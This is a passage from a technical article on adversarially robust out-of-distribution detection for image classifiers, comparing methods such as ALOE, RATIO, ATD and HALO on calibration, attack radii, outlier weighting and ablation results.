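Here |Bₘ| is the number of images in bin m, and n is the total number. Suppose the network has a mean confidence of 0.55 on 60 of 100 images and classifies 95% of them correctly. On the other 40, its mean confidence is 0.90 and it classifies them all correctly. The error is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 28%. A network that is too confident can have the same error as one that isn't confident enough.

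Temperature rescaling is the standard way to correct a network's confidence. It divides the logits by a temperature T, as ODIN does for a different purpose. A T above 1 flattens the predictions, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Augustin and colleagues tried 500 values of T between 0.05 and 2.71 for each network and kept the one with the lowest calibration error on a validation set. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that other researchers collected to match the original.

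| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error before (%) | T | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.8 | 1.61 | 0.7 |
| AT-0.5 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| OE | 14.1 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| ACET | 31.5 | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 25.0 | 0.41 | 5.7 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 26.1 | 0.43 | 4.6 |

The plain network is overconfident, so its best temperature is above 1. The four networks that trained on outliers all need a temperature well below 1. Since AT-0.5 is almost calibrated before temperature scaling, attacks on inliers can't be the cause of RATIO's 26.1%. Scaling with T = 0.43 raises a prediction of 0.55 on one class, with 0.05 on each of the other nine, to 0.97.

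Augustin and colleagues also calculated the calibration error on a test set that matched the training mixture, half inliers and half randomly labeled outliers. Before rescaling, RATIO-0.25's error fell from 20.0% on inliers alone to 6.6% on the mixture, while AT-0.5's rose from 1.1% to 24.2%. So RATIO's confidence is roughly right for the mixture it trained on, while AT's is right only if outliers never appear.

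The formula also implies that underconfidence should be mild when the auxiliary outliers look nothing like the inliers. In that case, p_out is close to zero wherever inliers occur, so q is close to 1 and λ has almost no effect on inliers. This happens with SVHN, where RATIO-0.25's error before rescaling is only 1.2%. On CIFAR-100 the error is 22.8%, and on Restricted ImageNet it is 15.4% for the network with the smaller inlier radius. Rescaling lowers these two errors to 2.1% and 1.1%.

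Augustin and colleagues report that rescaling has only a minor effect on detection, but it can change the order of individual images. Suppose one image has a probability of 0.50 on each of two classes and almost nothing elsewhere, and another has 0.45 on one class and about 0.06 on each of the other nine. Before rescaling, the first image scores higher. At T = 0.43, the first stays at 0.50 because its two classes remain tied, and the second rises to 0.92.

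If λ is read as a forecast of how often outliers will appear, a traffic-sign system that meets one outlier for every hundred signs should use λ = 0.01, and training would almost ignore the outliers. On CIFAR-100, even λ = 0.1 gave much worse detection than λ = 1. It therefore seems better to choose λ for detection and calibrate the confidence afterwards. Past outlier frequency is also a poor guide to the frequency under attack, because the attacker decides how many outliers to send.

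### What changes when both sides are under attack

The derivation doesn't apply directly to the joint objective, because PGD moves each image to wherever the network does worst, which depends on the network. If the balls around inliers and outliers never overlapped and the network could represent any function, λ would not matter. The network could minimize both losses for any λ above zero by giving the correct class a probability of 1 throughout every inlier ball and predicting the uniform distribution throughout every outlier ball. In practice λ does matter, because some balls may overlap and the network can't fit all of them perfectly.

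A one-dimensional example shows how limited capacity makes λ matter more under attack. Suppose each image is a single number, with an inlier at 0 and an outlier at 3. The detector's score is 1/(1 + e^(−2(b − x))), which falls from 1 to 0 as x passes the boundary b. Training can move b but not the factor 2, so the score cannot drop abruptly. The loss is −log of the inlier's score, plus λ times −log of (1 − the outlier's score). If an attack can move each number by up to 1, the worst position for the inlier is 1 and the worst position for the outlier is 2.

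| λ | Attack | Best boundary | Inlier's score | Outlier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 1 | both sides | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | both sides | 1.74 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 2 | both sides | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Halving λ raises the outlier's score by two points without an attack and by ten points with one. An operator could still undo this by moving the threshold, since in one dimension the boundary can only shift left or right.

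In two dimensions the boundary can also change shape, and a new threshold can't undo that. Azizmalayeri and colleagues show this with a small example built to explain their detector, ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator). They placed inliers in one region of a plane and outliers in another to its right, and scattered random "generated" points over the whole plane, redrawing them every epoch. They trained a small network to label each point as in or out. They then repeated the training with attacks of radius 1 on different groups of points and drew the regions the network accepted.

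- With no attacks, the boundary followed the distributions closely.
- With attacks on the inliers only, the accepted region grew outwards and left a margin around them. The margin was narrower on the right, where the outliers were.
- With attacks on the outliers only, the boundary moved in tightly around the inliers on the side facing the outliers. The network became slightly more robust on outliers, but a small push could now carry an inlier across the boundary.
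- With attacks on both, the margin around the inliers widened in the directions without outliers, and the result looked like a mixture of the previous two.

A separate run with attacks on the generated points did not make the network more robust on outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect this is because those points change every epoch.

They conclude that robustness on inliers and robustness on outliers "may be at odds with each other". Between an inlier and a nearby outlier, expanding the region that the detector accepts makes it more robust on the inlier but less robust on the outlier. In directions without outliers, the margin can grow without reducing robustness on outliers. The two kinds of robustness are therefore only partly at odds, and how strongly depends on how close the outliers are.

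This is why they advise choosing the outlier weight with care. Their weight α isn't quite λ, however. ATD's objective always gives inliers weight 1, real outliers weight α and generated outliers weight 1 − α, so raising α moves weight from generated to real outliers without changing the total. The example is also a set of pictures for a detector with only two possible answers. It has no error rates and varies which points the attack moves, not α, so it makes the conflict plausible but doesn't measure it.

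The example is consistent with RATIO's results, where training on attacked outliers made the network more accurate on attacked inliers. A network can keep this robust accuracy while its confidence on inliers falls below the detector's threshold, so a larger λ could improve the classifier under attack while making false alarms easier to trigger. Testing this would take a sweep over λ with attacks on inliers alone and on outliers alone. The sweep would be larger for later methods such as HALO, which add further weights to the objective.

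## Which norm and radius should each side get?

The norm and radii should cover the changes an attacker could make without altering what the image shows, as far as possible without hurting the classifier's performance too much. ALOE and RATIO use quite different settings, and neither paper varies them enough to show which are better.

| | ALOE | RATIO, 32×32 images | RATIO, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
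| Norm | l∞ | l2 | l2 |
| Inlier radius ε_i | 1/255 | 0.25 or 0.5 | 1.75 or 3.5 |
| Outlier radius ε_o | 1/255 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Chen and colleagues chose l∞ because most research on adversarial examples uses it. Augustin and colleagues also wanted a network whose decisions people can interpret, and earlier work had found that attacks on l2-robust networks tend to produce recognizable features of the predicted class. They note that the joint objective allows a different norm on each side, but they use l2 on both.

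### Converting between the norms

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. The corners of an l∞ ball of radius ε, where every value has changed by ε, are the points furthest from its centre in l2 distance, at √(3072 · ε²), or about 55.4 · ε.

| l∞ radius | l2 distance to a corner |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 |

An l2 ball of radius r contains the l∞ ball of radius r/55.4, as well as perturbations that change a few values by much more than r/55.4.

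| l2 radius | Largest l∞ ball inside it | Largest change to a single value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 64/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 128/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 255/255 |

RATIO's smallest ball therefore contains ALOE's default ball, and RATIO's outlier ball contains even the l∞ ball of radius 4/255. A network that resisted every perturbation in RATIO's balls would also resist ALOE's default attack on both inliers and outliers. Training on l∞ balls of radius 1/255 doesn't ensure the same resistance to l2 attacks, because an l2 attack of radius 0.25 can change one colour value by a quarter of its range.

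How much damage each attack does depends on g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, so the best l2 attack of radius r raises the loss by about r·‖g‖₂, and the best l∞ attack of radius ε raises it by about ε·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The two attacks are equally harmful when r = ε·‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. If the gradient is equally large at all 3,072 values, an l∞ attack of radius 8/255 raises the loss as much as an l2 attack of radius 1.74. If it is equally large at a quarter of them and zero elsewhere, the equivalent l2 radius is only 0.87.

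The l2 radius that matches a given l∞ radius depends on the network and the images. Augustin and colleagues trained their networks only with l2 perturbations, then attacked them in both norms. On CIFAR-10, RATIO-0.5 classified 44.1% of inliers correctly at l2 radius 1.0 and 37.7% at l∞ radius 8/255, so the l∞ attack was stronger. On SVHN the figures were nearly the same, at 27.1% and 28.2%.

Some of the robustness gained from training on attacked outliers carries over to a norm not used in training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RATIO-0.5 scored 37.7%, against 30.6% for adversarial training with the same inlier radius.

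### Why larger images need larger l2 radii

RATIO's l2 radii are seven times as large on Restricted ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which matches the ratio of the image sides, 224/32 = 7. This factor makes sense because enlarging a perturbed CIFAR-10 image, so that each pixel becomes a 7×7 block of identical pixels, leaves the picture and the perturbation looking the same but repeats every changed value 49 times. The perturbation's l2 norm therefore grows by a factor of √49 = 7.

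Without the scaling, an l2 radius of 1.0 on a 224×224 image would allow an average change of only 0.66/255 per value, compared with 4.6/255 on a small image. An l∞ radius doesn't need scaling because it limits each value separately.

The scaling keeps the average change per value constant, but it doesn't make the attacks equally hard to resist. A larger image can also hold finer patterns than a small one.

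### What a larger inlier radius buys

The next table compares RATIO's two inlier radii on all four datasets. Each cell gives the percentage for the smaller radius, then the larger. Accuracy under attack uses inliers perturbed within an l2 radius of 1.0 (7.0 on Restricted ImageNet), and worst-case AUROC uses outliers perturbed within the same radius.

| Inliers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Worst-case AUROC |
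|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5 → 91.1 | 34.2 → 44.1 | 84.3 → 83.6 |
| SVHN | 96.8 → 94.3 | 20.3 → 27.1 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 → 69.2 | 16.3 → 23.9 | 54.5 → 55.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 95.5 → 93.9 | 12.7 → 15.4 | 94.1 → 94.2 |

Doubling the inlier radius lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 to 5 points, but raises accuracy under a strong attack by more than that and leaves detection almost unchanged. Augustin and colleagues recommend RATIO-0.25 for CIFAR-10 because it loses little clean accuracy compared with the plain network and is about as robust as adversarial training with an inlier radius of 0.5.

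The AUROC column is weak evidence that the inlier radius doesn't matter for detection, since the attack did not perturb the inliers. A larger inlier radius should help mainly against attacks that try to get real inliers rejected, which the test did not include.

The classification results give a rough idea of the missing figure. By the argument used for ALOE, at least 59% of CIFAR-10 test images have a point within an l2 radius of 1.0 where RATIO-0.25's confidence is 0.50 or lower. For RATIO-0.5 the share is at least 47%. Because these are lower bounds, they suggest but don't prove that RATIO-0.5 is the better detector under inlier attacks. Someone who expects attackers to try to cause false alarms should probably test the recommended 0.25 before adopting it.

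### Why the outlier radius can be larger

The outlier radius sets how far from an outlier the confidence must stay low. Augustin and colleagues plotted the mean confidence around unseen Tiny Images pictures as the attack radius grew. Confidence became high at small radii for plain training, outlier exposure and adversarial training, but only at relatively large radii for ACET and RATIO, which had trained on outlier balls of radius 1.0.

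Enlarging the outlier ball also seems to reduce clean accuracy less than enlarging the inlier ball. RATIO-0.25 has an outlier radius four times its inlier radius, yet on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is only 0.5 points below that of adversarial training with the same inlier radius and no outliers. On CIFAR-100 the drop is just under 1.5 points, and on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet there is no drop. Doubling the inlier radius reduced clean accuracy more on every dataset.

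One likely reason is that all outliers have the same target, the uniform distribution, so their balls can overlap without conflict. The balls of a cat and a dog conflict where they overlap because the network would have to make two different predictions at the same point. Large outlier balls can therefore conflict only with inlier balls.

There is still a good argument for ALOE's single radius. An attacker who can change each pixel in a photo of a mailbox by one brightness level can do the same to a photo of a stop sign, so a test with equal radii matches what that attacker can do. Unequal radii make sense in training, where a designer may accept weaker protection against false alarms in return for a more accurate classifier.

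The best outlier radius is still an open question. Augustin and colleagues used 1.0 (or 7.0) for every ACET and RATIO network and attacked the outliers with the same radius at test time, so their results don't show whether 0.5 would have done nearly as well or 1.5 would have done better.

### When the balls overlap

The two radii can't both grow without limit. In the one-dimensional example, with an inlier at 0 and an outlier at 3, suppose the detector accepts everything below a boundary b. Then b must be above ε_i to accept the whole inlier ball and at most 3 − ε_o to reject the whole outlier ball.

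| ε_i | ε_o | b must be above | b can be at most | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

In the last row, the inlier ball runs from −1 to 1 and the outlier ball from 0.5 to 5.5, so they overlap between 0.5 and 1. The two losses have conflicting targets there. Suppose there are ten classes, λ = 1, and both PGD searches end at 0.75. The inlier loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and the outlier loss is lowest when it gives every class 0.1. The total loss is lowest when the correct class gets 0.55 and each other class gets 0.05, as for an image with equal inlier and outlier densities. The inlier loss is then 0.60 instead of its minimum of 0, and the outlier loss is 2.76 instead of its minimum of 2.30.

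No other training method could avoid the problem. If the inlier and outlier balls share a point z, the lowest score in the inlier ball is at most S(z), and the highest score in the outlier ball is at least S(z). An attacker who perturbs both images can therefore always make the outlier score at least as high as the inlier, whatever the detector, the number of dimensions or λ. The balls overlap unless the two images are more than ε_i + ε_o apart.

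This also explains why attacking both sides with equal radii in effect doubles the attacker's budget to 2ε. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also make this point, but consider an attack on only one side more reasonable in practice. For a detector with a fixed threshold, though, the two-sided test seems better, because the operator has to choose the threshold before knowing which side will be attacked. In the earlier example, the inlier scored 0.90, the outlier scored 0.50, and an attack could move any score by 0.25. A threshold of 0.60 withstands the inlier attack and a threshold of 0.80 withstands the outlier attack, but no single threshold withstands both.

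A test that attacks only one side can also miss an overlap. In the last row of the table, attacking only the outlier brings it no closer than 0.5 while the inlier stays at 0, so a boundary at 0.25 separates them. RATIO's detection test attacks only outliers.

Real photographs are rarely close enough for their balls to overlap. At ALOE's default radius, an inlier and an outlier would have to be within two brightness levels of each other at every colour value. For RATIO-0.25, their l2 distance would have to be below 1.25, but even two copies of the same photograph are 1.30 apart if one is six levels brighter throughout. Only near-copies are therefore close enough to overlap, and Tiny Images may still contain some after the removal of the CIFAR pictures.

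The more common difficulty is probably that the balls don't overlap but leave little space between them. Suppose an inlier and an outlier are 5 apart in l2 distance, and the confidence has to fall from 1 to 0.1 between them. Without attacks, it can fall over the whole distance, at 0.18 per unit. With an inlier radius of 0.25 and an outlier radius of 1.0, it has 3.75 units and must fall by 0.24 per unit. With an outlier radius of 3, it has only 1.75 units and must fall by 0.51 per unit. A network that can't change its prediction that abruptly has to give up some protection on one side, and which side depends on λ.

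### When does a perturbation change the picture?

A radius is too large if some perturbation in the ball changes what the image shows. If a perturbed outlier contains a recognizable cat, for example, the detector should arguably accept it as an inlier, and training the network to be unsure about it would be harmful.

To look for this limit, Augustin and colleagues altered test images, using 500 steps of Auto-PGD to maximize the probability of a chosen class within l2 radii from 0.5 to 3. With a plainly trained network, this produced high-frequency noise and very high confidence. With robust networks, it produced features of the class, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. These features emerged at a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Augustin and colleagues doubt that anyone should enforce l2 robustness beyond that radius.

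Augustin and colleagues set RATIO's outlier radius to exactly 1.0. Some of the outliers that RATIO attacks in training may therefore already carry faint features of a class, and some of its "failures" at test time may be defensible. Others are not, because the paper also shows outliers on which RATIO's confidence rises to 1.0 although no interpretable features appear.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue for larger radii than ALOE's. They say that earlier work protected accuracy on clean images by using perturbations as small as 1/255 or leaving the inliers unattacked, although a perturbation of 8/255 is barely visible. They show inliers and outliers that look alike before and after an 8/255 attack on an adversarially trained network, but whose detection scores change a lot. If their argument is right, a detector that withstands only 1/255 is still vulnerable to many changes that nobody would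 notice.

Both groups could be right about their own norm, even though the corner of an l∞ ball of radius 8/255 lies at an l2 distance of 1.74, well beyond the point where Augustin and colleagues saw class features. The norms limit different kinds of change. An l2 attacker with a radius of 1.0 can concentrate the whole perturbation on an 8×8 patch and change each of its 192 colour values by 18/255, enough to sketch an ear. An l∞ attacker can change those values by at most 8/255. The l2 ball allows stronger changes when the perturbation covers fewer than about 1,000 values, a third of the image, and the l∞ ball allows stronger ones when it covers more.

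Both judgments also rest on looking at example images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues sensibly avoided using a plain network for theirs, because an attack on one only finds noise and can't show whether the ball contains a more meaningful change. But a few images that keep their meaning don't prove that every point in every ball does, especially for classes that differ in small details. Augustin and colleagues found, for instance, that generated changes from car to truck were often hard for a person to interpret.

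For larger images, the l2 norm may be a poor fit at any radius. On Restricted ImageNet, features of the new class often appeared as transparent shapes over the original image. Augustin and colleagues attribute this partly to the l2 limit, which favours many small changes over a few strong ones, and suggest replacing it with a more localized limit.

### How ALOE fares as the radius grows

Chen and colleagues varied ALOE's radius from 1/255 to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The table gives worst-case AUROC in percent under PGD attacks on both inliers and outliers. ADV trains adversarially on inliers alone, and AOE adds clean outliers.

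| Radius | CIFAR-10, ADV | CIFAR-10, AOE | CIFAR-10, ALOE | GTSRB, ADV | GTSRB, AOE | GTSRB, ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.73 | 78.39 | 91.26 | 94.83 | 98.35 | 98.95 |
| 2/255 | 56.01 | 66.92 | 83.26 | 89.92 | 94.82 | 95.90 |
| 3/255 | 49.88 | 54.43 | 73.46 | 80.85 | 88.72 | 91.21 |
| 4/255 | 48.02 | 59.16 | 75.52 | 81.17 | 83.84 | 89.52 |

ALOE has the highest AUROC at every radius, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC falls 16 points between 1/255 and 4/255, and its FPR95 rises from 54% to 83%. On the GTSRB traffic signs, its AUROC falls 9 points, and attacking the outliers in training matters more as the radius grows. ALOE and AOE are practically tied there at 1/255, but at 4/255 ALOE accepts 16% of the attacked outliers and AOE accepts 38%.

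In the CIFAR-10 column, ALOE oddly does better at 4/255 than at 3/255. This is impossible for a fixed network if the attack finds the true worst case, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Enlarging the ball can't raise any inlier's lowest score or lower any outlier's highest score, so it can't raise AUROC.

Either the attack was too weak at the larger radius, or Chen and colleagues trained a new network for each radius, but they don't say which. The training commands in the README of ALOE's code, *robust ood detection* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020), contain no setting for the radius, so they don't settle the question either.

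Their other results make retraining the more likely explanation. Five of the detectors they tested, including the plain network and outlier exposure, use no adversarial training and so have no training radius to change. The AUROC of all five falls on both datasets when ε goes from 3/255 to 4/255. AUROC rises only for methods whose training depends on the radius, including ADV on GTSRB and AOE on CIFAR-10, where AOE gains almost 5 points. The number of PGD steps in training also depends on ε by a formula, which would be pointless if the training radius were always 1/255.

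If Chen and colleagues did retrain, each row compares different networks, each trained only once. The two-point rise between 3/255 and 4/255 could then easily be chance, and so could part of the ten-point drop before it. The overall decline is too large to dismiss, but it mixes two effects. Larger balls are harder to protect, and ALOE's short training searches can cross the ball at 1/255 but not the larger ones.

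The attack may also get weaker relative to the ball as the radius grows, because crossing the ball takes at most two of the attack's ten steps at 1/255 but up to eight at 4/255. This could be why outlier exposure's score on GTSRB falls by 14 points from 2/255 to 3/255 but by less than 2 points from 3/255 to 4/255. The results at the larger radii may therefore overstate the robustness of every method in the table. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE at 8/255 and found it far less robust.

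Chen and colleagues report clean accuracy only for a radius of 1/255, where ALOE barely lowers it on CIFAR-10. Their larger radii probably lowered it more, since RATIO loses 2.4 points when its inlier radius doubles.

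## How have later methods changed the two losses?

Later methods still train against attacks, but they change the losses on the attacked images or leave out one of the two attacks. HALO, from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, keeps both losses and splits each into a loss on the clean image and a penalty on how far an attack can move the prediction. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, attack only the outliers, which they generate with a neural network. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train without outliers.

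| Method | Inlier half of the joint objective | Outlier half |
|---|---|---|
| HALO | replaced by a clean loss, a penalty and a helper term | replaced by a clean loss and a penalty |
| Botschen and colleagues | attack dropped, clean loss kept | loss kept, search replaced by a single step |
| Li and colleagues | attack kept in a different form, two losses added | dropped |

### Clean error and boundary error

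HALO builds on TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Augustin and colleagues used as a baseline. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds. The clean error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to carry them across. Every error under attack is one or the other, so

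robust error = clean error + boundary error

A detector's errors divide in the same way. In the earlier example with eight images and a threshold of 0.65, the clean error is 25%. The attack pushes three more inliers and two more outliers across the threshold, so the boundary error is 62.5% and the robust error is 87.5%.

Reducing clean error can increase robust error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the attack radius, with two alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong on half of them, with or without an attack.

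Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors, so Zhang and colleagues replace both counts with smooth upper bounds. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and its output f(x) is positive for one and negative for the other. At a boundary error, some perturbation δ flips the sign of the output, so f(x)·f(x+δ) is zero or negative. Because e^(−a) is at least 1 when a is zero or negative, the largest value of e^(−f(x)·f(x+δ)/c) in the ball is at least 1 at every boundary error, for any positive constant c. It is never below zero elsewhere, so its average is at least the boundary error rate.

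With more than two classes, TRADES minimises the average of

CE(F(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(F(x), F(x+δ))

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and attacked inputs. The second term doesn't use the label, so it is small whenever the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, even if that prediction is wrong. The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the training gives up for stability.

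### From a classifier to a detector

Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply TRADES to a detector instead of a classifier. Their outlier score is the entropy H(x) of the prediction, which is high when the prediction is flat, minus a threshold τ, so that a positive result means "outlier". With the exponential loss, the clean term for an auxiliary outlier is exp(τ − H(x)), which falls as the entropy rises. Since KL(F(x), U) = log K − H(x), where U is the uniform distribution, raising the entropy brings the prediction closer to uniform, which is also the aim of outlier exposure.

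The penalty only needs to keep the entropies of the clean and attacked images similar, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues penalise the divergence between the two full predictions, as TRADES does. For example, if an attack moves a probability of 0.91 from one class to another and leaves 0.01 on each of the other classes, the entropy stays at 0.50, but the divergence is 4.06. Keenan and colleagues also apply the detection loss only to outliers, because cross-entropy already lowers the entropy on inliers. The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved therefore doesn't carry over to the final loss, and the evidence for that loss comes from experiments.

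The full loss is

E_inliers { CE(F(x), y) + β₁ · max KL(F(x), F(x+δ)) + γ · CE(F(x̃), ỹ) }
+ η · E_outliers { KL(F(x), U) + β₂ · max KL(F(x), F(x+δ)) }

- η weights the whole outlier half, like λ in the joint objective. Its default is 2.
- β₁ and β₂ weight the penalties on inliers and outliers. Both are 3 by default.
- γ weights the helper term, which uses a altered image x̃ and a label ỹ. Its default is 0.5.

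Since η also multiplies β₂, the outlier penalty has a total weight of 6, twice that of the inlier penalty.

This loss is closely related to the joint objective. If the network gave a clean inlier's correct class a probability of 1, the divergence from that prediction would be −log F(x+δ)_y, which is ALOE's inlier loss. If its prediction on a clean outlier were uniform, the divergence would be ALOE's outlier loss minus the constant log K. The two objectives differ when the clean prediction is imperfect. For example, the earlier inlier's correct class falls from 0.91 to 0.40 under attack while a rival rises to 0.52. ALOE's loss on it is 0.92. HALO's clean loss is 0.09 and its divergence is 0.71, so with the divergence weighted by β₁ = 3 the total is 2.22, most of which penalizes the change in the prediction.

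HALO also inherits a weakness of the joint objective. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that as training converges, the search for adversarial inliers becomes an attack on the detector. This is only partly right, because the perturbation that causes the largest divergence may still produce a confident wrong answer, which the detector accepts.

As written, the clean outlier term can't exceed log K, and its gradient almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain that an outlier belongs to a particular class. With ten classes and a top probability of 0.999, its derivative with respect to the top logit is about 0.009, compared with 0.90 for the cross-entropy in ALOE and RATIO. The term therefore corrects moderately confident predictions on outliers much faster than extremely confident ones.

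### The helper term and excess margin

HALO's helper term comes from a method for classifiers. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the data than necessary in certain directions, which lowers accuracy. They counter this by adding training examples with deliberately wrong labels. HALO builds one such example for each inlier.

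1. Find the perturbation δ that changes the network's prediction most within the training radius.
2. Give the perturbed image x+δ to a second network, trained without attacks, and record its predicted class as ỹ.
3. Double the perturbation to get x̃ = x + 2δ.
4. Train the robust network to assign x̃ to the class ỹ.

Suppose x is an image of a cat and the perturbation makes the ordinary network answer "dog". The penalty trains the robust network to keep answering "cat" at x+δ, and the helper term trains it to answer "dog" at x+2δ. The boundary then has to fall between one and two perturbation lengths from the image, instead of further out.

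Lyons Keenan and colleagues expected this to help detection as well, because classifiers with higher clean accuracy tend to be better at spotting unfamiliar classes. A possible drawback is that the region of low confidence around the boundary also moves closer to the inlier, so an attacker with a slightly larger radius than the one used in training could reach it sooner and trigger a false alarm.

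HALO needs slightly more computation than the joint objective. With ten search steps, it takes about 25 gradient passes for each pair of an inlier and an outlier, compared with 22 for the joint objective with the same search. It also needs the second network. Training HALO with a ResNet-18 took about an hour and a quarter on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Why attack both sides?

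Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a small two-dimensional example to show that neither attack replaces the other. Two squares near the centre hold two classes of inliers, and two squares in opposite corners hold outliers. All the squares have sides of length 3, and an attack can shift each coordinate by up to 1.5. They trained a small network with two hidden layers in four ways and marked every point with confidence above 0.9 as accepted.

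- With ordinary outlier exposure, the network classified every clean point correctly and separated inliers from outliers perfectly, but attacks could carry points across both kinds of boundary.
- With the penalty on inliers only, the network gave the right class throughout the reachable region around each inlier square. Around the outlier squares, some points still passed as inliers.
- With the penalty on outliers only, the outliers were safe and the inliers were not.
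- With both penalties, they report perfect boundaries for classification and detection.

The last result needs a small correction, because an attacker can still cause a few false alarms along the line where the reachable regions of the two inlier classes touch. On that line, a two-class network can't have a confidence above 0.50.

HALO's example supports training on both attacks, but it is an easy case. The regions that attacked inliers and outliers can reach are always at least one unit apart, so a detector can protect both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues placed outliers right next to the inliers in their two-dimensional example, and the two kinds of robustness partly conflicted. HALO's example also draws outliers from the same squares in training and testing, so it leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is detecting outliers unlike those seen in training.

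The two kinds of robustness are less distinct on real images. On CIFAR-10, TRADES trains with attacks on inliers and uses no outliers, yet its AUROC is 60.8% when an attack perturbs only the outliers. In the same test, outlier exposure trained without attacks has an AUROC below 6% on every outlier set.

### What each term adds

The ablation on CIFAR-10 uses a ResNet-18, an l∞ radius of 8/255 in training and testing, and six sets of test outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the weights to give the networks about the same robust accuracy, close to 47.6%, which makes the detection results easier to compare. HAT is Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method for training the classifier, with the helper term and no outliers. All values are percentages averaged over three training runs, and the last three columns show which side the attack perturbs.

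| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.57 | 47.98 | 71.94 | 57.61 | 60.76 | 46.26 |
| HAT | 83.64 | 47.62 | 76.34 | 58.17 | 62.58 | 43.73 |
| HALO without helper | 83.40 | 47.10 | 90.21 | 75.73 | 77.88 | 58.83 |
| HALO | 84.22 | 47.55 | 92.04 | 77.62 | 80.17 | 60.41 |
| HALO with outlier helper | 83.85 | 42.84 | 90.89 | 70.50 | 76.43 | 51.13 |

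Most of the gain comes from the outliers. HAT and HALO use the same β and γ, and adding the outlier half raises AUROC by 16 to 19 points in every column without lowering either accuracy. The outlier half contains both a clean term and a penalty, and no row of the ablation includes only one of them. The ablation therefore doesn't measure how much attacking the outliers helps beyond including them, as the comparison between AOE and ALOE did.

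The helper term adds about two points of AUROC, on clean images and under each attack. The standard deviation between runs is about one point without the helper and 0.2 to 0.3 points with it, so the gain is small but probably real. Training without the helper also uses β = 6 instead of 3, because it requires the larger penalty to reach the same robust accuracy. Some of the gain on clean images may come from the smaller β that the helper makes possible.

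Adding a second helper term, for outliers, worsened all the results, especially under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect this is because the training outliers differ from the test outliers. A tight margin around each training inlier is enough because new inliers look much like the training ones, whereas a wide margin around each training outlier may protect unfamiliar outliers.

On CIFAR-100 the picture is less favourable.

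| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 57.99 | 22.80 | 69.52 | 47.62 | 48.68 | 30.04 |
| HAT | 58.29 | 23.25 | 69.72 | 47.14 | 48.31 | 29.16 |
| HALO without helper | 60.44 | 22.88 | 77.22 | 49.60 | 49.37 | 26.71 |
| HALO | 60.54 | 22.78 | 77.24 | 52.02 | 52.02 | 30.05 |
| HALO with outlier helper | 62.14 | 21.48 | 75.69 | 47.39 | 49.22 | 26.29 |

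HALO improves clean detection by almost eight points over TRADES. When the attack perturbs both inliers and outliers, the two methods tie at 30%, far below chance, and HALO without its helper does worse than TRADES. On this dataset, the outlier penalty adds almost no protection against the two-sided attack, which it is meant to defend against.

The number of classes doesn't seem to be the main reason. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as outliers, AUROC under the two-sided attack fell from 30.7% with 25 classes to 24.1% with all 100, and nearly all of the drop came between 25 and 50 classes. Training on fewer classes also meant training on fewer images, which may have hidden part of the benefit of having fewer classes.

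### What the weights do

Lyons Keenan and colleagues changed one weight at a time on CIFAR-10 and averaged three runs for each setting.

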